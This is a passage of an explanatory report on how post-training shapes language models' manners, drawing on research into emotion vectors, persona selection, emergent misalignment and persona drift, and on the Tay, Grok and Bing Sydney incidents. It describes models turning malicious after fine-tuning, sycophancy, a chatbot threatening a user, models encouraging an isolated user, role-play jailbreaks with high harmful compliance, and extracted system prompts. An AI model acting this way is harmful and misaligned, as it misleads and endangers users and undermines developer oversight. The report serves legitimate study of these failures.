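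*MTI* (2026) scores a model's temperament from its behaviour instead of its self-description. This takes about 193 runs per model, whereas a 50-item questionnaire takes one request. The paper argues that the extra runs are worthwhile because, for instance, a model's description of itself as agreeable wouldn't show whether it changes its answer under repeated pressure. Three of the four scores, including the one for compliance, differed by 0.40 to 0.50 between a base model and its tuned version. The fourth, sociality, differed by only 0.02. If other model families show the same pattern, a developer who wants a sociable assistant would have to choose a suitable base model or change the pretraining data. The paper calls for replication before anyone relies on this.

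### Emotional tone in Claude

Researchers can also look inside a model for signs of emotional tone before it writes anything. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5 at Anthropic. They chose 171 emotion words and, for each one, had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character who feels that emotion, without using the word. They averaged the model's internal activity over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average over all emotions. The result, called an emotion vector, is a direction in the model's activity that corresponds to the emotion.

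These vectors respond to meaning as well as wording. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, activity along the vectors changed with the dose, even though the rest of the sentence stayed the same. The vectors also affect behaviour. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about a task made it more likely to prefer that task, and adding the "hostile" vector made it less likely.

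To find the effect of post-training, Sofroniew and colleagues gave the base and finished models the same neutral and emotionally charged prompts and measured the vectors just before each reply. The finished model showed more activity for "brooding", "reflective", "vulnerable" and "gloomy". It showed less for "playful" and "enthusiastic", but also for "spiteful" and "obstinate". The changes were similar for neutral and charged prompts, with a correlation of 0.90, so post-training seems to have shifted the model's emotional tone generally rather than just its response to charged prompts.

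The replies changed in the same direction. When a user called the model perfect, the base version said it was "flattered" and mentioned its limitations. The finished version disputed the praise and called it "a bit uncomfortable" to receive. Another user said they had stopped talking to most people because only the AI understood them. The base version expressed concern but also mentioned "maintaining our special connection". The finished version called the isolation a warning sign.

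Post-training made Claude more even-tempered in one respect, by reducing both gushing and spite, but it also made its tone gloomier. The researchers think training may have pushed the model away from flattery as well as hostility. In another experiment, adding the vectors for "happy", "loving" or "calm" increased sycophancy, while subtracting them made replies harsher. Making an assistant more cheerful may therefore also make it more flattering.

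The comparison assumes that each vector means the same thing in both versions, and earlier work at Anthropic supports this. One of the base model's replies describes it as an AI assistant created by Anthropic, so the measurements show how post-training changed a model that could already play an assistant. They don't show a lasting mood, because the vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The researchers also stress that the measurements don't show that Claude feels anything.

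### Distress-like outputs in Gemma

Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, tested how steady models stay when a simulated user keeps rejecting their answers. They gave nine models from seven families number puzzles with no solution, questions of fact or opinion, and ordinary user requests. After every answer, the user told the model to try again, sometimes neutrally and sometimes with scorn. Claude Sonnet 4 then scored each reply, about 4,000 per model, from 0 to 10 for expressions of frustration, despair and self-criticism.

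In the longest test, which had eight turns, over 70 per cent of the conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached a score of 5 or more. The rate was below 1 per cent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. Gemma's average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth, so a test with a single question would have missed most of the effect. All three researchers have ties to Anthropic, and an Anthropic model did the scoring. As a check, they had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini rescore 260 of the replies, and 78 per cent of its scores were within one point of the originals.

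Gemma's worst replies broke down into capital letters and rows of crying faces. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed coherent, but one reply offered its "deepest, most sincere apologies" for an "astounding inability" to solve the puzzle. Replies like this are excessively courteous, but they aren't well-adjusted. Claude Sonnet 4.5's highest-scoring reply had just one word in capitals, and GPT-5.2 stayed almost entirely technical.

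To see whether post-training was responsible, Soligo and colleagues compared the base and tuned versions of Gemma, Qwen and OLMo. Base models don't reliably answer chat messages, so the researchers gave each model the opening of a reply to continue. They took these openings from 20 frustrated replies by Gemma and had Claude paraphrase them to reduce traces of Gemma's style. Some openings stopped after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, and others ran up to the first emotional words.

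The output of all three base models showed similar amounts of frustration. On the ordinary text questions, 14 per cent of continuations from OLMo's base model were very frustrated, compared with 8 per cent for Gemma and 5 per cent for Qwen. Post-training lowered frustration in OLMo and Qwen but raised it in Gemma. When the opening was still neutral, 6 per cent of the tuned Gemma's continuations became very frustrated, compared with 2 per cent for its base model and none for the tuned versions of the other two. That is about 30 out of 500 continuations for the tuned Gemma and 10 for its base model. All of them came from the same ten openings, so the difference is less certain than the number of continuations suggests.

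Google hasn't published the details of Gemma's post-training, so the researchers couldn't trace the increase to a particular step. They also had no access to Gemini's base models. Gemini's similar behaviour suggests, but doesn't prove, a common cause at Google.

A small amount of preference training nearly removed the problem. The researchers first got calm replies from Gemma by adding reassurance to the puzzles, such as telling the model that it is naturally calm and that proving a puzzle impossible is also a win. Even then, 10.5 per cent of the replies scored 5 or more. They kept only the calmest replies, removed the reassurance from the prompts, and paired 280 of these replies with frustrated ones to the same puzzles. After one pass of DPO over the pairs, the average share of very frustrated replies across all the tests fell from 35 per cent to 0.3 per cent. Training on number puzzles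 also made the model calmer on other questions, and its scores on mathematics, reasoning and emotional understanding didn't drop.

SFT on 650 calm replies, by contrast, didn't reduce frustration even on the puzzles. This may seem surprising, since SFT appears to set much of an assistant's basic manner. SFT may have failed here because it showed Gemma only calm replies, while DPO also showed it replies to avoid. The result suggests that training on comparisons can matter a great deal when the two replies differ mainly in tone.

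The repaired model was less likely to become frustrated but couldn't reliably recover once it was. The researchers cut off some of the most distressed replies 200 tokens before the end and had the repaired model continue them. In 38 per cent of cases the continuation still scored 5 or more, about as often as with the base model. Signs of negative emotion in the model's middle layers also fell, which suggests that DPO hadn't only taught the model to hide its frustration, at least in Gemma.

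In these studies, tuned models from every developer tend to be polite, although few experiments have compared their politeness with a base model's in free conversation. Tuning affects style less consistently, and how calm a model stays depends on its developer. Gemma kept apologising as it broke down, so training a model to be polite doesn't guarantee that it will stay calm.

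## How deep the good manners go

Post-training makes most assistants courteous, but we can't tell from the size of the change how firmly it holds. Researchers have given three accounts of what the training does. It may add a thin layer of style to an otherwise unchanged model. It may select one character from the many that the base model learned to imitate. Or it may rewrite the model, leaving no original underneath. Few people hold any of these views purely, and some experiments fit two of them, but they lead to different expectations of how a model will behave outside its usual setting.

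### A thin layer of style

The best-known argument that the good manners are a thin layer comes from *LIMA* (2023), which fine-tuned a LLaMA base model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Crowdworkers then compared the model's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. It did better than DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and a model trained on 52,000 examples. According to an expert's summary in *OpenScholar* (2024), people rated its answers as good as GPT-4's or better in 43 per cent of cases. The LIMA team saw this as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning mainly teaches it which familiar formats to use with people.

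LIMA is good evidence that a model can learn an assistant's style with little training, but not that tuning changes only style. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objects that such studies produce an assistant through superficial methods only "to a certain degree", and don't assess how much of the change is superficial.

Tests of the claim about abilities have had mixed results. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) cites two of them. In the work by Guo and others, models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in pretraining, but in the work by Donoway and others, small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The hypothesis is more plausible for manners than for chess, because a base model can already write courteously when the preceding text calls for it.

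### One character among many

The idea behind the selection account predates its name. The 2022 essay "Simulators", by a writer known as Janus, distinguishes a language model from the characters it simulates. A base model that continues a quarrel between two strangers writes both sides, so neither stranger's temper is the model's own.

In 2025 the blogger nostalgebraist applied this idea to assistants in "the void". *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarises the argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character because developers never fully defined it, and that the model fills the gaps with sometimes conflicting patterns from pretraining and post-training.

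Marks and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, named this idea the persona selection model, though they don't claim it is original. To predict a speech or a forum post, a model has to represent something about the person who wrote it, so pretraining teaches it to imitate many people, fictional characters and machines. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the assistant. Each training example is evidence about the assistant's character, and the model becomes more like a character who would give the answer in that example.

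Some of their evidence is odd behaviour that developers probably didn't want. Claude Sonnet 4.5, explaining why humans crave sugar, wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, running a vending-machine business, promised to deliver a customer's goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Both make sense if the assistant is built partly from human characters.

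Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. Some people picture the model as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, that has its own aims and uses the polite assistant as a mask. Others compare it to an operating system that runs the character but has no aims of its own. Other views fall in between. For example, a model rewarded for keeping users talking might learn a simple mechanism for switching to whichever character held a particular user's attention, even though none of the characters aimed to prolong the conversation.

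The account also implies that training only a model's manner is risky, because a model trained never to express frustration might learn to portray someone who feels frustrated but hides it. Soligo and colleagues' measurements suggest that this didn't happen in their repaired Gemma.

### A rewritten model

Lin (2026) argues in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RLHF adjust the same parameters that store the model's knowledge and skills, so they produce a different model rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral one. The model wasn't neutral before this training either, because the pretraining text already reflects the norms and omissions of its sources.

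Lin's main example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. In the official app, separate software interrupts or overwrites replies on politically sensitive topics. That filter can be removed, but the model itself also refuses to answer or gives the party line. When a longer question includes a sensitive part, the model may stop reasoning step by step. Independent groups have reduced the refusals by training the model further or by editing the parameters most associated with them, while largely preserving its abilities. Lin concludes that the censorship is a substantial part of what the model learned, but that it can be partly edited.

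The fact that tuning changes the parameters doesn't settle the dispute, because training on LIMA's thousand examples changed them too. Supporting the rewriting account requires evidence that training altered more than the style of an assistant's replies.

The three accounts suggest different results when researchers remove the chat format or train the model a little further.

| Account | Without the chat format | After a little more training |
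|---|---|---|
| Thin layer | The base model's register returns | Courtesy wears off, whatever the new examples contain |
| Selection | The preceding text determines which character appears | Manners change to fit the kind of character the examples suggest |
| Rewriting | Some trained habits persist where no assistant is speaking | New habits mix with old ones, with side effects elsewhere |

### Without the chat format

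Post-training uses conversations in which markers label the user's and the assistant's turns. Marks and colleagues gave post-trained Claude models text without these markers. When Claude Opus 4.6 received an unmarked request for a poem about cats, it continued with lines of computer code instead of a poem, as if the request were a field in a programmer's notebook file. A base model might do the same, so this result fits both the thin-layer and the selection accounts.

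Other results suggest that training also affects what a model writes outside the assistant's role. In one experiment, a user promised to toss a coin and give the model a harmless task for heads or a repugnant one for tails. The user's message stopped just before the outcome, and the model had to continue it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Over 50 versions of the test, its base model usually gave the two outcomes about equal probability. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also changed the subject every time it was given the opening of a document about making a biological weapon, though nothing in the format called for an assistant.

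Habits the assistant learned in training have therefore spread to text that isn't in its voice, as the rewriting account predicts. Defenders of selection can reply that the assistant's traits have leaked into the model's other characters. Tuning seems to add little that is new, since under 1 per cent of the internal features that Minder and others examined were specific to the tuned model. These features often concern refusals, false information or the model's emotions. Marks and colleagues don't report whether courtesy also spreads beyond the chat format, and training may instil a refusal to help with weapons much more deeply than a habit of saying "please".

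### Drift from the default character

*The Assistant Axis* examines what happens when the chat format stays but the conversation becomes unusual. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The roles differed most in how closely they resembled the default assistant. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant end of the scale, and bards, hermits and ghosts were near the other. The axis in the paper's title runs from the average role to the default assistant.

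They then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. When helping with coding and writing, the models stayed close to the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, they moved well away from it, whichever model played the user.

The latest user message was a good predictor of where the model's next reply fell on the axis, accounting for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation, but a poor predictor of how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The movement is therefore less gradual than the word "drift" suggests, and a model can return to the assistant's range. In one conversation, a user assigned Qwen a criminal role and later asked it ordinary how-to questions. Its activity moved back into the assistant's range, and it then refused half the time when asked for something illegal,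 having complied before.

Leaving the assistant's range doesn't by itself make a model harmful. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but a model playing a demon gave more harmful answers. Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with harmful answers on the next turn. This fits the selection of a character better than a thin layer of manners, since it matters which character replaces the assistant.

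The case studies are worrying because the tone of the replies remained kind. Qwen told a user whose beliefs worried their family that they were "touching the edges of something real". It promised another user, who was increasingly isolated, that it would be with them forever. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. A test for insults alone would have passed all of these replies.

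The researchers could prevent much of this with a method they call activation capping. They set a minimum for the model's position on the axis and raised its activity to that minimum whenever it fell below. In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful answers to role-based requests by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. The researchers conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" a model to its default character. But they simulated the users and tested no frontier models, so drift may be rarer or take other forms in the assistants most people use.

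Replies can also drift towards the default. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) tested three models, from DeepSeek, OpenAI and Google, over many turns after instructing them to be sarcastic or cold. The sarcastic versions became less adversarial, though Gemini 2.5 Flash changed least, and the cold versions of all three became warmer. *The Assistant Axis* cites work by Li and others in 2024 that explains such fading: a model's attention to its system prompt decreases as a conversation continues. A series of ordinary questions may outweigh an old instruction to be sarcastic, just as a series of emotional confessions may outweigh the default manner. Because recent messages have the stronger influence, the default manner is stable in ordinary use and weaker elsewhere.

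### The direction for rudeness

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. These work much like the emotion vectors in Claude, and researchers can add one to strengthen a trait, but they come from comparing replies written under a prompt that encourages the trait with replies written under one that discourages it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can find a persona vector from only a description of the trait.

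*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) looked for the origin of four such directions: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous. The researchers used copies of OLMo 3 7B that its developers had saved at 17 points in pretraining. Working directions were available after only 0.22 per cent of the training. The evil direction reached full strength early, which the researchers attribute to how common and simple evil is online. The humorous direction had barely emerged by the end of pretraining.

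Directions from the base model also worked on the finished assistant. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that pretraining sets a persona with these traits, and that post-training inherits it and "only tunes its volume". *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports a similar result for emotion, which researchers could detect as accurately in the internal activity of base models as in that of tuned ones. Both results favour the idea that post-training selects among existing traits rather than completely rewriting them. However, testing directions from the base model would miss anything that post-training added.

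After SFT, the rude direction had less effect on the model, while the other three had more. The researchers attribute the drop to the polite tone of the demonstrations. This is the most direct support so far for the view that SFT gives an assistant its basic courtesy, although the experiment measured how easily researchers could make the model rude, not how often it was rude unprompted. The evil and sycophantic directions weakened only with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the later reinforcement learning added little. The researchers found qualitatively similar results for persona vectors in a second model, Apertus 8B.

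### From bad advice to general malice

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests paired with code containing security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, a result they called emergent misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated and extended the experiment at OpenAI. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, a subtly wrong one and an obviously wrong one. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o, each on one kind of answer in one field, then asked each copy 44 questions on other subjects. They counted a reply as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

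Models became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields, but not after training on correct ones. When asked for quick ways to make money, one model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. The rate of misalignment depends on the model, the data and the grader. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that the share of misaligned replies from Llama 3.3 70B rose from zero to 40.7 per cent after training on risky financial advice.

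These controls are evidence that good behaviour isn't just a thin layer. If it were, further training on correct advice should have worn it down too. Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but had never trained to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7 per cent before training on the bad advice, because of failures in a few narrow areas, and afterwards became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. So safety training hadn't simply been hiding the malice.

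Wang and colleagues looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder that divided the model's activity into 2.1 million features. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded in ordinary text to quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features responded to sarcasm. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made normal GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. When the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward another model, o3-mini, for wrong answers, its written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona.

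Marks and colleagues explain the result by asking what kind of character would give such answers. To use invented figures, suppose a model treats the assistant as 99 per cent likely to be a competent helper and 1 per cent likely to be malicious. The helper leaves a security hole in 1 per cent of programs, and the malicious character in 50 per cent. One flawed program raises the probability of malice to 34 per cent, and a second raises it to 96 per cent. But if the user had asked for flawed code, both characters would write it, and the probability would stay at 1 per cent. In experiments by Wichers and others and by Tan and others, adding such a request to the training examples did prevent the broader misalignment, even though the flawed code was the same. This effect is hard to explain if training only wore away a coating.

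Real training doesn't follow this arithmetic exactly. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers in the training data, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the health answers were wrong, but only when three-quarters of the code answers were. Marks and colleagues themselves think it goes too far to treat tuning purely as updating beliefs about a character.

The damage was easy to reverse. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment caused by flawed code to 0.1 per cent, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 per cent. The model given health advice still wrote more insecure code than the one given secure code, so the coding habit partly survived after the broader misalignment had nearly disappeared, which fits the rewriting account.

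Later work makes the effect look less orderly. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced the misalignment and at first found that a few good examples removed it almost immediately. That quick recovery depended largely on the length of the replies in the training data. After evening out the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again. They suspect that some of the reported behaviour reflects the datasets and tests rather than a stable change in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that misalignment varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity before the bad training partly predicted how well it would do on each question afterwards. This suggests that bad training builds on differences the model already had, as selection would predict. But a single malicious character is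 probably too simple an explanation.

Malice is also different from rudeness. Dangerous medical advice would count as misaligned here even if it were courteous, while a harmless insult wouldn't. The sarcasm features are the best sign that tone also changed. One of them was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice, and these models also gave more satirical or absurd answers.

### Pretraining on texts about AI

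If post-training selects a character, changing the characters in the pretraining text should change the assistant. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with different amounts of text about how AI systems behave. Adding synthetic documents about badly behaved AI increased misalignment, while adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered the misalignment score from 45 to 9 per cent. Post-training weakened these effects but didn't remove them. Research on the origins of sycophancy lacked this kind of comparison, though Tice and colleagues measured misalignment rather than flattery or courtesy.

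Models with different pretraining still differed after post-training. This is hard to explain if good behaviour is only a style added at the end of training, and it also weakens the idea that post-training rewrites everything.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found a smaller effect before post-training. It tested a model whose pretraining data included texts about the desired character from the start. At the end of pretraining, that model scored 52.1 per cent on a test of agreement with a written constitution, against 49.3 per cent for an ordinary model, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a separate test of risky behaviour, it led by an average of 3.9 points throughout. Most of the benefit appeared only after post-training that tied the character to the assistant. The texts seem to have made a character available without making it the default, which is close to the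 selection account.

Selection accounts for most of these results better than the rival explanations do, including the effect of asking for flawed code and the influence of texts about AI. Explaining the coin toss and the refusals outside the chat format requires some rewriting by training, as well as selection. "A thin layer" still fairly describes how little training it takes to teach the style. The evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests, though, because Jack Lindsey of Anthropic co-wrote *The Persona Selection Model*, *The Assistant Axis* and the original work on persona vectors.

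### When the helpful reply is rude

Post-training teaches a model both to be polite and to follow instructions. These goals usually agree, because most people who ask for help want a civil answer, but they conflict when someone asks for a rude character. If a novelist needs dialogue for an insulting innkeeper, a rude reply is the helpful one. OpenAI's raters had to judge the sarcastic Marv by this standard. Under the reweighting formula, an instruction can bring back hostile replies that training had made rare.

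Marks and colleagues compare training a model to insult people on request with praising a child for playing a bully in a school play. That child learns to act, whereas a child praised for actual bullying learns to bully. Similarly, the model needn't become insulting at other times. What it learns depends on whether the training examples include the request.

Tuning can also make a model more responsive to an assigned character. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) compared how much personas changed models' answers before and after tuning. In OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning strengthened the effect in 157 of 171 combinations of personal attribute and task, although differences by gender shrank. Across pairs of models, the average effect after tuning was 0.76 to 4.96 times as large as before.

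Developers want operators to be able to switch off a model's warmth but not its ban on helping with weapons, so the model has to learn which habits an instruction may override. The models tested in *The Assistant Axis* hadn't learned this well. They gave harmful answers to between 0.5 and 4.5 per cent of harmful questions when asked directly, and to between 65.3 and 88.5 per cent when first assigned a character likely to comply. These open models are older and smaller than the leading assistants of late 2026, so the figures may not apply to those assistants, but they show that obedience to a role can extend far beyond manners.

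A rude reply may look much the same inside the model whether or not someone asked for it. Wang and colleagues found sarcasm features that, in records of ordinary chats, responded most strongly to instructions to be a sarcastic assistant, but bad advice could activate them without such an instruction. Persona vectors also respond to system prompts, examples in the conversation and training. We may therefore be unable to tell from internal activity alone whether someone requested an outburst from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, xAI's Grok, or an agent playing a character on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Someone with access to the model could learn more by removing the instructions and earlier messages and checking whether the rudeness persists.

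## Documented cases of strange output and their causes

Companies have investigated several notorious outbursts by their own chatbots, and at least one tested individual lines of its instructions to see which mattered. They can read records that nobody else sees, but they also have a reason to blame malicious users or a rogue employee, which is less embarrassing than blaming their own training. Outsiders have to work from the outputs, the timing and whatever instructions become public.

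### Users: Tay

In March 2016, Microsoft released a Twitter chatbot called Tay that wrote like a teenager. Microsoft said on Tay's website that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets". Tay soon posted racist and antisemitic messages. According to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*, Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets.

Microsoft's chatbot Tay went from "humans are super cool" to "full nazi" in under 24 hours, according to a tweet reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* (2016). Many people concluded that Tay had simply picked up the opinions of Twitter users. In Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee instead blamed a coordinated attack by a small group who had exploited a vulnerability, though he admitted that the company had made a critical oversight.

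Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. PCWorld's *Microsoft deeply sorry Tay chatbot will bring it back when vulnerability fixed* reports a common suspicion that users told Tay to "repeat after me", and that Tay both repeated what they said and added it to its vocabulary. When a chatbot repeats a slur on request, the output shows only that somebody requested it. But if the chatbot stores the slur and uses it unprompted on the next person, that person can't tell that a stranger planted it.

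Microsoft may have written some of Tay's other replies. Wikipedia describes almost identical tweets in which Tay condemned Gamergate, an online harassment campaign, and said that all genders are equal. Some observers took the repetition as a sign that Microsoft had scripted or edited the answers.

It's fairly certain that users provoked Tay on purpose, because Microsoft could read the conversations and its explanation didn't make the company look very good. It's unclear how much Tay learned from its attackers. We also can't learn much about post-training from this case, because Microsoft released Tay years before developers began training chat assistants with RLHF.

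### Standing instructions: Grok in May 2025

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up "white genocide", a conspiracy theory about the killing of white farmers in South Africa, in unrelated conversations. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes a long reply on the subject to someone who had asked about a picture of a dog. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes Grok giving a baseball podcast the player statistics it had asked for, then adding a monologue about farmers. When users complained that the replies were off-topic, Grok apologised and then brought up South Africa again.

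Many people suspected Musk, who had promoted the same theory. SpaceDaily reported that Grok told one user its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic. This explanation turned out to be broadly right, but a chatbot's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence because it can be plausible without being true.

xAI's statement, which Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy* quotes, dates the change to about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time. Someone had modified Grok's prompt without authorisation so that it "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The change had bypassed the company's normal code review, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). xAI restored the previous prompt and promised to publish its prompts from then on.

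The evidence that an instruction caused the behaviour is strong even without xAI's word. The behaviour began suddenly, and unrelated users got replies about the same irrelevant subject. A question about baseball can't explain a reply about farm killings. By 21 May, after xAI had restored the prompt, Grok was using mainstream academic sources to answer questions about South Africa.

xAI has never said who made the change. Gizmodo guesses that it was Musk, but admits there is no proof and that employees might have acted to please him. In February, xAI had blamed a former OpenAI employee for another change, which stopped Grok from naming Musk and Donald Trump as leading sources of misinformation.

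The May change may also have affected other answers. On 15 May Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust and said someone might have manipulated it for political reasons. The Decoder suggests this was a side effect of the change, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives". However, the prompt's wording comes from Grok itself, and xAI hadn't confirmed a connection.

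Removing an instruction can help show whether it caused a strange output, as in the February case. After xAI took out the lines protecting Musk and Trump, Grok's answers about them stayed softer than they had been before the lines were added. The Decoder suspects that xAI was also influencing Grok in some other way, perhaps through further training. The off-topic replies in May, by contrast, seem to have stopped once xAI restored the old prompt.

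### Instructions and context together: Grok in July 2025

Over the weekend of 4 July 2025, xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". By 8 July the chatbot was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler", and xAI removed the line the same day. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, pointed to the new line, Grok's training and the material it draws on as possible causes. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) quotes Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University and wasn't surprised, because such models learn from so much unfiltered web text. Musk blamed users, writing on 9 July that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

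A few days later xAI published a more detailed explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces. It said that a software update at about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July had accidentally restored some old instructions, which remained active for 16 hours. To find out which lines had caused the hateful replies, xAI ran "multiple ablations". An ablation removes one part of a system and compares the results with and without it. xAI presumably removed a line, gave Grok the same posts again and checked whether its replies were still hateful.

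xAI identified three lines as responsible. One told Grok that it wasn't afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The last asked it to respond like a human and be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce whatever earlier posts in a thread had expressed, including hate speech.

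Two of these lines don't mention politics and could appear in the instructions of any friendly chatbot. Reflecting the tone of a post about tomatoes would be harmless, but in a thread full of antisemites it means behaving like a base model and continuing in the register of the preceding text. Musk's complaint about users was partly right, because Grok was following what people had written, but he left out the instruction to do so.

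xAI's account is more convincing than the early guesses because it rests on experiments. Still, the company named the three lines without publishing how often Grok wrote hateful replies with and without each of them, so nobody else can judge their relative importance. Musk also complicated the account on 12 July. In a post that Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025) reproduces, he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage" coming from the foundation model. The two explanations are compatible if pretraining supplied the hateful register and the instructions brought it out. But if better instructions alone couldn't keep Grok away from it, the three lines weren't the whole cause.

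The word "MechaHitler" soon reappeared, this time because of a search result. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation of the fault, which occurred in Grok 4, a newer model. When a user asked for its surname, Grok 4 searched the web because it didn't have one, found the viral story about "MechaHitler" and gave that as its answer. xAI adjusted the prompt again.

### A long conversation and disputed training: Sydney

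In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. Users discovered that it sometimes called itself Sydney and could become hostile. When it found that Marvin von Hagen had published its rules on Twitter, it told him, "My rules are more important than not harming you". *AI #1*, by thezvi, includes the exchange.

Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into a tone that Microsoft hadn't intended. The company explained that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes reflected the tone of the person asking. Mikhail Parakhin, an executive who worked on Bing, added on Twitter that the model could lose track of who had said what. It would then predict what the user would say next instead of replying, so quarrels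 tended to continue. Microsoft limited the length of conversations soon afterwards.

This account fits how base models continue a quarrel, but it doesn't explain why Sydney was much less calm than OpenAI's own assistant, ChatGPT, when OpenAI had supplied the underlying model for both. Some people took Sydney as evidence that RLHF stops working in larger models. In a comment on the forum post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern proposed instead that Sydney had never gone through RLHF. Gwern guessed that Microsoft had taken an early GPT-4, fine-tuned it in a hurry on sample dialogues and connected it to a search engine.

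Gwern at first had only indirect evidence that Microsoft had skipped RLHF when training the chatbot. A Microsoft presentation on the training seemed to describe only supervised learning. The *Wall Street Journal* later reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft before the launch that the model needed more training to reduce "inaccurate or bizarre responses". Gwern regarded this as further proof. The warning supports the idea that the launch was rushed, but "more training" could mean several things, including a longer round of RLHF.

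Other commenters compared Sydney with research on sycophancy. Perez and colleagues had found that large models tend to agree with the user, which made Sydney's arguments with users surprising. Gwern replied that Sydney was usually polite and cooperative when people asked normal questions, but went wrong when they started an argument or a search returned something provocative. Gwern also suggested that older chatbot dialogues in the training data might have taught it to bicker. Nobody in the discussion could test these ideas, because none of them had the model.

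People also argued over long texts that users had gotten Sydney to produce and believed were its secret instructions. Gwern pointed out that the texts mentioned abilities the chatbot couldn't have, so it had probably made up parts of them. Another commenter had extracted the text many times and thought most of it was real. Even if that commenter was right, any given line could still be made up, so it would be risky to explain Sydney's angry replies by quoting one.

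More recent research suggests that a model's training affects how much a long conversation can change it. Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* describes a study in which researchers repeated 100 false statements to chatbots up to 50 times. GPT-3.5 rejected 96 of them at first, but by the end it had accepted 18. Under the same repetition, the rate of agreement across seven models ranged from about 0.08 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3 per cent for GPT-3.5. The study measured agreement with falsehoods rather than hostility.

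Long or hostile conversations almost certainly contributed to Sydney's outbursts, since Microsoft and its critics describe the same triggers. A lack of RLHF is a plausible explanation, but confirming or ruling it out would require training records or access to the model.

### A persona file: the agent that attacked a programmer

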